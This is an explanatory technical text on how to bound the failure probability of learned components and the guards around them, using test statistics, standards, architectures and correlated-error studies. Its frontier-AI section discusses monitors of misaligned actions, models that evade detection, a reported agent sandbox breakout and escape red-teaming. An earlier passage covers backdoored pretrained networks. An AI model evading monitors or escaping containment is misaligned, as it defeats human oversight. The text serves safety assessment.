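Zhao and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain how a program can have a 1% chance of being imperfect, given that a finished program either contains a dangerous fault or does not. They compare developing a program to drawing one from an urn that holds all the programs comparable teams might write for the same problem with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the proportion of draws that would produce an imperfect program.

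A pfd involves a similar thought experiment about demands, but testers can sample thousands of demands, whereas a project usually has only one program. It is also unclear which teams and methods count as comparable, and the proportion may depend heavily on which ones are included. Assessors can instead treat the 1% as a degree of belief about this program, as they do when they put a value on P(B). They then don't need to imagine a population of comparable programs, but they still have to justify the number.

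Littlewood and Rushby think that probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible for formally verified software. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they chose 10⁻² for their example. If the final checks reveal even one fault, the claim of perfection fails, and they would have the developers replace the whole channel.

A track record could provide firmer evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, base the probability on the operating experience of similar earlier systems. By the formula for tests without failures, a team would need 299 earlier programs, all perfect, to give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of its programs are imperfect. To lower that 1% to 10⁻⁴, it would need about 30,000. Few teams have written that many safety programs, and years of service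 without failure cannot prove that any of them was perfect. So a value of 10⁻⁴ has to rest mainly on judgement about how simple the channel is and how good the proof is.

That may be why practitioners have not taken up the idea of using claims of correctness in this way, although many authors have recommended it, as Strigini and Povyakalo observe in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors would do so even with the simplified methods. The reviewer asked why assessors who are unwilling to describe their beliefs in full would commit themselves to a few selected figures when the legal consequences of a mistake are the same. Zhao and colleagues reply that a few figures are much easier to justify than a full distribution, and that an assessor who cannot justify even those should decline to give any. That assessor can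 still claim A's own pfd for the pair, since adding B cannot make the pair miss a demand that A would have handled.

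## What can be claimed for a learned component by itself

The simple channel in the previous section can support a strong claim because its design is small enough to check. A learned component has no written design to check, since its behaviour comes from training on data. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes one for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A camera on the wing takes pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters uses each picture to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline.

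Tests of a learned component can in principle support a probability of failure on demand of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, which is weak assurance or slightly better. Adding design analysis to testing supports stronger claims for conventional systems, but such analysis is largely missing for learned components.

### Why analysis contributes little

Analysis normally starts by comparing a program with its requirements. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why this fails for most learned components. A requirement such as "identify people in an image" does not determine the right output for every image. If engineers could write a rule that did, they could probably program it without machine learning. In practice the training data, including any mistakes in them, become the specification.

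Analysts also cannot trace a network's failure to its cause, because no single number in the network makes it miss a pedestrian. By contrast, an engineer who finds a wrong pressure limit in a reactor-trip program knows which demands it affects and can correct it. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. Static analysis can usefully show that the program running the network will not crash, but it cannot show whether the network's answers are right.

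The earlier figure of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 successful tests came from conservative Bayesian inference and depended on 95% confidence that the program had no faults. Hardly anyone could defend that belief about a network with two million parameters. Unless the assessor can defend some other belief about the component, the same tests guarantee no bound on its probability of failure.

### Ten thousand images without an error

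Suppose testers draw 10,000 images at random from those the taxiing aircraft will meet, having decided that an estimate wrong by more than two metres is dangerous. The network makes no such error. By the formula for tests without failures, they can claim with 99% confidence that it makes dangerous errors on at most

4.6 ÷ 10,000 = 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ of images

Going much further is expensive because someone has to know the right answer for each image. Adelard points out that learned components mostly do jobs that used to need a person, so a person usually has to label or review each test. At 30 seconds an image, the 46,050 images for a bound of 10⁻⁴ take about 380 hours. A bound of 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 working years, and 10⁻⁹ more than 20,000. (Some tasks escape this. A precise positioning system could supply the aircraft's true distance from the centreline automatically.)

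Many networks also output a confidence score with each answer. Adelard advises against relying on these scores in operation, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance that the answer is right.

### From images to journeys

Passengers care about the risk per journey, and each journey involves many images. If the camera takes ten images a second and the aircraft taxis for ten minutes, the network processes 6,000 images. At the limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per image, it would make an average of 2.8 dangerous errors per journey. The number of journeys with at least one dangerous error depends on how the errors are distributed across journeys.

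| Pattern of errors | Journeys with at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 94% |
| In runs of 300 images (30 seconds) | 0.9% |
| On every image of an affected journey | 0.05% |

The top row may be the safest, although it looks worst, because one wrong estimate lasts a tenth of a second and the steering barely has time to respond. An error that lasts 30 seconds could take the aircraft off the taxiway. Long runs of errors are plausible because consecutive images are almost identical, and low sun or a wet surface affects all of them.

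Grouping images into journeys also affects how much testing is needed. If the 10,000 test images were consecutive, they would cover less than two journeys. To claim a pfd of 10⁻³ per journey with 99% confidence, the testers need 4,603 complete journeys without a dangerous failure, or nearly 28 million images.

Errors that look tolerable individually can also be dangerous in combination. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then classified her at different times as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. The system had detected her in some form for several seconds,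 so a test that only checked for detection of an obstacle in each image might have counted most of the images as successes.

### Test data and real data

Developers often make a test set by setting aside part of the data they collected for training. According to Adelard, testing on this set shows that the network fits the data, but it cannot reveal a deficiency that both parts share. Adelard gives the example of a network for finding anomalies in X-ray images that learns to recognize the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. If the test images come from the same hospitals, the network will do well on them but fail elsewhere.

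Developers may also distort the proportions deliberately. Leaks are rare in a plant, but a network that detects them needs many examples, so its training data should contain a higher proportion of leaks than real operation does. A test set split off from these data has the same excess, so the network's error rate on it is not a pfd unless the testers reweight the results.

Even an accurate test set goes out of date. If 1% of operation comes to involve conditions the tests did not represent, and the component might fail every time in those conditions, the bound on its error rate rises from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to

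0.99 × 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻²

This is 23 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. The component will probably do better than that, but the test results don't show by how much.

### Rare cases that do not thin out

Developers can correct a component whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of unusual situation there are. Suppose unusual situations occur in 1% of journeys. There could be ten kinds that each occur once in 1,000 journeys, or 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. For each case, the table gives the chance that the next journey includes a kind nobody has met before.

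| Journeys so far | 10 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.0001% | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.37% |

If the component fails in a tenth of unusual situations, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) per journey starts at 10⁻³ in both cases. After 100,000 journeys and a perfect correction for every kind of unusual situation met so far, the pfd in the second case is still 9 × 10⁻⁴.

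Testers can estimate which case they are in by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of journeys, a method I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. In the second case, about 905 kinds would have turned up exactly once in 100,000 journeys, giving the correct 0.9%.

This doesn't invalidate a claim of 10⁻³, since a random sample of journeys contains unusual situations in the right proportion, but it does make much lower figures hard to reach. Language models seem to resemble the second case. The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that training to suppress the models' bad outputs is bound to be imperfect because the models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

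### Wrong labels and new versions

A wrong label usually makes a correct answer look like a failure. The testers then inspect the disagreement and correct the label. A wrong label is harmful when it matches a wrong answer from the component, because nobody notices the error. If wrong labels hide nine in ten of the component's dangerous errors, the upper bound on its probability of failure on demand rises to 4.6 × 10⁻³.

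This could easily happen if software does the labelling. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them. If testers also use an AI system to label their images, both systems may overlook the same pedestrian in the dark, much as separately written programs fail on the same difficult demands.

Retraining a network on changed data can alter its answers to every input, whereas programmers who correct a conventional program can often show which parts the change affects. Adelard says that even presenting the same data in a different order can significantly affect the result. Any change to the data or the training process is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. A team that retrains every month and wants to claim 10⁻⁴ each time needs 46,050 successful tests a month.

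Those tests should use new images. A network with an error rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ has a 1% chance of passing a test of 10,000 images without an error. If a team trains 100 such networks, and they err on different images, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The team will keep that one, although it is no better than the others. Adelard considers assurance likely to be infeasible in most cases for components that keep learning in service.

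### Demands chosen by an attacker

A pfd is an average over demands that arrive by chance. An attacker instead looks for a demand on which the component fails and repeats it as often as possible. Once the attacker finds one, the pfd can no longer be used to estimate the harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how easy it is to find such demands for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people cannot see the difference, yet the classifier gives a completely different answer. Researchers have made masks that cause a given classifier to fail when laid over any image, and small stickers that make classifiers misread real traffic signs. A classifier could pass millions of tests on ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable, because they do not contain these patterns.

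Even blind guessing is a threat to software that an attacker can query quickly. If one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker who tries 100 random inputs a second will find one in less than three hours on average. A guided search may be much faster, and the attacker can share the result. For security, the effort an attack takes is therefore a more useful measure than how often random inputs fail.

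The attacker may also have prepared the failure in advance. Most commercial uses of machine learning start from a network that another company has trained, and Adelard warns that the origin of the network's code and training data is often unclear. The network could contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave only on a particular trigger. Random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger, so thousands of passed tests would give the buyer very little evidence that the network has no backdoor.

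### Models without a single operational profile

The camera on the taxiing aircraft is used for only one task, whereas people use a general-purpose language model to write software, answer customers and do research. Each use brings a different mix of demands, so the model's developer cannot state a single pfd that applies to all users.

One way around this is to test each type of use separately, because the pfd for any mix of uses cannot exceed the highest pfd among them. Suppose the developer lists 50 types of use and wants 99% confidence that none has a pfd above 10⁻³. Since the doubts about the 50 claims may add up, each claim needs 99.98% confidence. That takes about 8,500 tests per use without a failure, or 426,000 in total. A developer could run these automatically if the answers were easy to check. But the result covers only the uses on the list, and only while the mix of demands within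 each use stays the same.

Checking the answers is often difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that for many of these tasks people can hardly specify what a correct answer is, although they may recognize one. Without that specification, testers cannot say which demands count as failures. A model can also cause harm without failing, for example by doing exactly what a user asks when the user is a criminal looking for a weakness in a computer system.

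### How much credit training should earn

Engineers disagree about what to do without design analysis. At one end of the spectrum Bloomfield and Rushby describe, an assurance case gives a learned component no credit, and the rest of the system must ensure safety even if the component behaves badly. At the other end, it gives full credit for careful training, testing and analysis of the component. Bloomfield and Rushby place themselves close to the first end, and treat learned components much as engineers have long treated bought-in software whose origins they cannot check. In their position paper they write that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy "typically provides little credible assurance".

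Several groups working on autonomous systems favour giving more credit. They propose to identify the hazards, derive requirements from them, collect training data that cover both, and train the network with well-regarded tools. Asaadi and colleagues try to attach numbers to such a case. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates a quantity together with its uncertainty, to describe the errors in the network's estimates of distance. This leads to the probability that the aircraft is within the permitted distance of the centreline. If the network places the nose wheel 0.5 metres to the left, its errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the limit is 2 metres on either side, that probability is about 99.87%. (These figures are invented.)

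Such a number is useful because it changes with the conditions, so the aircraft can slow down or stop when the uncertainty grows. But the remaining 0.13% comes from the tail of an assumed distribution. If the network also gives a nonsensical answer to one image in 500, for reasons unrelated to its normal errors, the true probability of exceeding the limit could be more than twice as high. Asaadi and colleagues list unfamiliar data among the risks of learned components.

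The disagreement matters more for some targets than for others. Suppose the way developers trained a component gives assessors some confidence that its pfd is below a certain bound, and they assume the worst about everything else. Suppose it then passes 4,603 independent tests drawn from the right operational profile.

| Belief before the tests | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
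| None | 1 |
| 10% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A claim of about 10⁻³ needs only a little credit in addition to the test evidence, so the two camps disagree little about it. A claim of about 10⁻⁵ depends on the belief in the last row, that a pfd below 10⁻⁶ is 90% likely. Justifying that belief requires explaining why good data and careful training make such a low pfd so likely for a component that nobody can inspect and whose methods have no service record like aviation's. Bloomfield and Rushby's scepticism is most convincing here.

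### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification might provide the missing reason, since a proof covers every input in a given range, including those no tester tried. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University verified properties of experimental neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons in its hidden layers. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chose among five manoeuvres. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, with "near" and the other terms defined as ranges of the five numbers.

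Later tools can handle larger networks, but size is still one obstacle to applying the method to a camera. The taxiing network receives 216,000 numbers per picture instead of five. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2025 that techniques for guaranteeing robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car.

The other obstacle is specifying what to prove. Nobody can define "contains a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, the way engineers can define "near" as a range of distances. Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel of a given image changes by no more than a small amount. This protects against some adversarial examples. It does not show that the original answer was right, since a network that never reports a pedestrian is also perfectly robust. Nor does it cover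 a new image that differs from all the checked ones by more than that amount.

Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that accurate perception matters, not robustness. They mention work that verifies some properties of lane detection, but add that conventional software can detect lanes too. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" aim to provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard them as speculative. Proof can give real support to a claimed pfd for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning, but it has so far given little support for perception.

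### What standards and regulators accept

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on learned components. It mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. A learned component could pass enough tests to show a probability of failure within the SIL 2 band, but the standard also requires evidence of systematic capability, which depends on the kind of design process that learning replaces.

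ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is meant to fill this gap and uses terminology consistent with IEC 61508. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes by whether existing safety standards can cover them, can cover them with additional measures, or cannot cover them at all. It does not assign them failure probabilities. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into a specification.

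The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, which Adelard summarizes as describing properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark for safety. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, such as how often a car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. If this happens more often than predicted in the safety case, the developers learn that something is wrong before anyone is hurt.

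The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for "Level 1" and "Level 2" machine-learning applications. These levels describe how a system shares work with people, from assisting them to working in a team with them, and are not levels of assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned components in aircraft. Using a learned component does not relax the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition.

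The Adelard report concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. It gives no figure, but the probability of failure on demand claimed for a learned component would presumably have to be higher than 10⁻⁴, the lowest ONR allows for conventional computer-based systems. The report is research that ONR commissioned, not a rule. Its agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not fully independent, since it builds on an earlier Adelard study of which Bloomfield was the first-named author.

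An unreliable AI component may still reduce the overall risk at a nuclear site, for example by sending a robot into an area that would be dangerous for people, so Adelard does not conclude that nuclear sites should avoid AI. An operator that uses such a component has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and that the system as a whole can withstand the component's failures.

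### What developers of frontier models claim

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about how to do this is at an early stage. They define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition requires a failure probability, whereas a nuclear operator has to state how often its protection system may fail.

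OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines, which do not apply to deployment. They apply to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and recommend measures such as cleaning up the training data, strengthening the sandboxes that isolate models, and monitoring what the models do. The article gives no failure probability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that safety cases had become part of the company's process by November 2026, and describes judging at each stage whether the combined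 protections are sufficient.

One of the guidelines would be fairly easy to quantify. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, which is the proportion of a model's misaligned actions that the monitor detects. If each misaligned action counts as a demand on the monitor, the monitor's pfd is one minus its recall. A recall of 99% is therefore a pfd of 10⁻², and by the usual formula testers could establish it with 99% confidence if the monitor detected all of 459 misaligned actions.

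The difficulty is obtaining 459 test demands that represent those the system will face in use. Testers can plant misaligned actions, but a capable model may behave differently when it tries to avoid detection. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. This is closer to an attacker's search than to random testing, so it can find weaknesses that random tests would miss. However, if the models fail to escape, that result does not establish a pfd for the sandbox.

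## Guards and diverse channels around a learned component

Tests can support a pfd of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ for a learned component, which is too weak for many safety functions. The system can still reach a stricter level if something else catches the component's failures. Bloomfield and Rushby hold as a general design rule that if engineers can justify only weak assurance for one component, the architecture has to include another that compensates for it. This is usually a guard, and how much it can compensate depends on what information about the world it needs.

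### A drone in permitted airspace and a car in traffic

Suppose a learned program flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside permitted airspace. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone crosses the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can assure both in the usual way, because neither has to interpret a camera picture. If the learned program heads out of the airspace once every ten hours and the guard formed by these two systems has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the guard fails to turn the drone back about once in 100,000 hours, whatever caused the program's errors.

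This guard fails if its position estimate is wrong, for example because someone is jamming satellite signals. It also doesn't protect against hazards inside the boundary, such as the drone falling on a person.

The safe part of the road around a car changes every second as other road users move, so a guard must locate them, but conventional software can recognize them only crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the software of a self-driving car into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to determine what the car does.

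Engineers can build a conventional guard for the action part. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out such rules, considers a pedestrian standing on a residential road. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate, she moves 25 cm in each phase, so a car must be able to stop outside a 50 cm radius around her.

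Conventional software can do this calculation reliably, but only for a pedestrian the perception system has detected. If perception has missed her, the guard will approve a path that hits her.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception. Similarly, when a language model writes a program, a conventional verifier may be able to prove that the program is correct, regardless of how the model produced it.

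### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight ways to arrange learned components and guards. In their list, an action guard checks the car's planned actions against a picture of its surroundings from learned perception. A backup guard uses only conventional components and builds its own, much cruder picture.

| Architecture | Where the assurance comes from | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
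| 1. Learned perception and action, no guard | Training and testing of the learned parts | Any dangerous failure of either part |
| 2. Backup guard added to 1 | The backup guard | A hazard the backup cannot recognize or stop |
| 3. Action guard added to 1, using the same picture | Only the check on actions | An object missing from the picture |
| 4. Both guards added to 1 | The backup guard | A hazard that gets past the action guard and defeats the backup |
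| 5. As 3, but the action guard has a different learned perception system | Diversity, with no comparison of the two pictures | An error in the guard's picture when the driver also makes a mistake |
| 6. Different perception systems build one picture for both driver and action guard | Diversity, which gives weak assurance | An error the systems share, or a mistake in merging their results |
| 7. Backup guard added to 6 | The backup guard | A hazard that gets past the merged picture and defeats the backup |
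| 8. As 7, with several specialized backup guards | The backup guards and the detector that selects among them | Selecting the wrong guard, or a hazard that none of them covers |

Every architecture with strong assurance gets it from a conventional backup guard. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an architecture no more assurable when the driver and the action guard have separate pictures than when they share one. Separate pictures still seem safer, since the second will sometimes contain a pedestrian that the first lacks, but an assurance case needs a figure for how often this happens, and nobody can give one.

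The learned layers are still useful in architectures with a backup guard. Bloomfield and Rushby compare them to a nuclear plant's limitation system, which keeps the running plant within safe limits. Only the shutdown system provides the guarantee, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so the limitation system is worth having if it makes them rarer.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a car whose learned driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency system, which cannot distinguish a box from a rock, would brake hard at the last moment. A second learned layer detects a possible obstruction earlier and has the car change lanes. This layer only has to reduce demands on the emergency system, not guarantee safety.

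*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also combines these elements in a design for automated vehicles. A voter compares the results of learned perception in the main path, and a simpler path without AI is the fallback.

### A calculation with three layers

Suppose a learned driver creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours. A second learned layer with its own perception misses one hazard in ten, and a conventional backup guard has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The second column gives the results if the second layer instead shares the driver's perception and misses nine hazards in ten.

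| | Separate perception | Shared perception |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards from the learned driver, per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Hazards the second layer misses | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Demands on the guard, per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Guard's pfd | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Unhandled hazards, per hour | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The learned driver by itself is too unreliable for SIL 1. The system with separate perception has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The guard reduces the rate by a factor of 10,000, and the second layer by a factor of ten.

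That factor of ten matters for the target of 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which is about a tenth of the rate for human drivers. If every unhandled hazard killed one person, the system with separate perception would meet the target, and the one with shared perception would miss it by a factor of three.

Passengers would also notice the difference. In a car that drives for an hour a day, the guard has to act about once in 27 years (10,000 hours) with separate perception and nine times as often, about once in three years, with shared perception.

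### The demands that earlier layers leave over

The calculation assumes that the guard's pfd is 10⁻⁴ on the demands that reach it. Engineers may have measured that figure on all hazards, but only those that the second layer missed reach the guard, and these may be harder.

Suppose 90% of hazards are plain, such as a stopped lorry in daylight, and 10% are obscure. The guard has a pfd of 10⁻⁵ on plain hazards and 9 × 10⁻⁴ on obscure ones, which averages about 10⁻⁴. If the second layer handles every plain hazard and misses every obscure one, it misses one in ten, as before. But the guard now faces only obscure hazards, and the result is

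10⁻⁴ × 9 × 10⁻⁴ = 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Without the second layer, the figure would be 9.9 × 10⁻⁸. The second layer stops 90% of the hazards but prevents only about 9% of the accidents, because the guard would have handled nearly all of those hazards anyway. Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty predicts this kind of overlap.

Some hazards could defeat every layer. In San Francisco, a car with a person at the wheel struck someone on foot. The collision left the victim beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi, and the taxi dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such a case.

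An assessor who knows nothing about the overlap can still multiply the driver's hazard rate by the guard's pfd on all hazards to get an upper bound of 10⁻⁷, which holds as long as the second layer creates no hazards of its own. Claiming 10⁻⁸ requires testing the guard on the hazards that get past the second layer. For 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the guard would have to handle about 46,000 of them without a failure. That many would take 460 million hours to arise on the road. In a simulator, testers could generate about 460,000 hazards and keep the tenth that the second layer misses, but the result would depend on how realistic those hazards are.

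### Errors that trained models share

Architectures that rely on diversity need learned components that seldom make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

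On Helm, pairs of models gave the same answer to an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. This is a bad sign for designers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models for a safety function.

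The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat more surprising than it is, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. But a guard that compares two models and raises an alarm when they differ will miss a shared wrong answer whatever the reason for the agreement. If both models are wrong on the same 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the guard misses errors on 3% of all questions.

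Using one model to grade another's answers has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Image classifiers share errors too. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or simple photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method of setting initial values. The correlation between the networks' failures ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, and using separate training data reduced it the most.

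When all three were different, the letter-reading networks each failed on about 10% of images, with a correlation of 0.58. By the formula for correlated channels, both failed on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their failures had been independent. Their failures coincided almost perfectly on the images they classified most confidently, though some of those images may have been mislabelled. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make unrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate.

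In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), Nagao and Machida tested detectors closer to those a car would use, on 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong on 19% of objects on average, counting both missed objects and false detections. Two detectors of different designs were both wrong on 9.6%, and all five detectors they combined were wrong on 4.4%. If each detector had that average error rate and they failed independently, two would both be wrong on about 3.8% and all five on about 0.03%. Detectors with similar designs shared more errors, with two versions of the same detector family both wrong on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair.

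Even these figures are optimistic, because they count an object as handled if any detector gets it right, and the car would need a way to tell which detector that was. Majority voting among all five detectors scored 0.559 on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, below the best single detector's 0.588. A vote among four of them did slightly better, at 0.609.

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than a safety function could tolerate, so the correlations may not hold for systems with lower error rates. The experiments do show that separate training does not make failures independent.

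### Mobileye's argument for two subsystems

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) proposes a more thorough kind of diversity. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, and Mobileye was testing each on its own in a separate fleet of cars. The company contrasts this with the common practice of merging data from all sensors into one picture, where the sensors complement one another but none can replace the rest.

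Mobileye says on its safety methodology page that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities for the two subsystems. It can therefore validate each subsystem against a much lower target than the whole car. In its 2020 article, the company says this requires "tens of thousands (instead of millions) of hours" of data.

Suppose an hour of driving counts as one demand, and each of two subsystems has a 10⁻⁴ chance of missing a critical object in that hour. If their failures are almost completely independent, the chance that both miss it is about 10⁻⁸. At 99% confidence, validating each subsystem takes about 46,000 hours without a miss, whereas showing 10⁻⁸ directly for the whole car would take 460 million hours.

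| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss in an hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |

A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise. Suppose both subsystems miss objects only in heavy snow, which makes up 1% of driving hours, and each has a 1% chance of a miss in any snowy hour. Each then has an overall pfd of 10⁻⁴, but both miss in the same hour with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. That is a hundred times the product of their pfds, even though the misses are independent within the snow.

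Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asked how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software crashes, but a shared cause such as water can disable both phones together.

The two subsystems are likely to share fewer failures than two networks that use the same camera, because physical conditions affect their sensors differently. Darkness, for instance, affects a camera much more than it affects lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving networks views of an object from different directions reduced the correlation more than their other methods did, but not enough to justify multiplying the networks' failure probabilities. They did not test a camera paired with lidar, so their correlations of about 0.6 can't be used as an estimate for Mobileye's system.

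They did, however, calculate that showing a correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system, which is Butler and Finelli's objection again. Separate validation can support the claim for each subsystem, but the claim for the pair also needs an argument about what could make both fail. Mobileye could strengthen that argument by testing the subsystems separately in snow, darkness and other difficult conditions, and multiplying their failure probabilities only within each condition.

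According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets developers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. Mobileye uses separate fleets to try to show that each subsystem can drive alone, but success would not establish that the subsystems fail independently.

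### When merging the sensors fails

The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 never established her path, because it kept reclassifying her. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the reclassifications partly to how the software merged results from its cameras, radars and lidar. Its priority scheme switched from one sensor system to another while the systems' own classifications were also changing.

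The merging step is in series with the sensors. If it mishandles one critical object in 10,000, the system's pfd cannot be much better than 10⁻⁴, even if the sensors never miss anything. Developers now use better methods than Uber's, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure these methods.

One remedy is to give the guard a simpler model of its surroundings. A driver needs to know whether an object is a pedestrian or a bicycle to predict where it will go, but a guard can keep a generous safety margin around any object, whatever it is. Such a guard would not have depended on the changing labels, although it would still have had to track the pedestrian's position.

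Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest reversing the direction of perception. The car would use its current picture of the surroundings to predict what each sensor should detect next, then correct the picture to reduce the prediction errors. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappeared, the large error would prompt a slower process to look for an explanation, such as a white lorry blocking the view and hard to see against clouds. They think this could justify modest confidence, enough for a layer that reduces demands on a backup guard but not enough to replace it.

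### False alarms and abrupt braking

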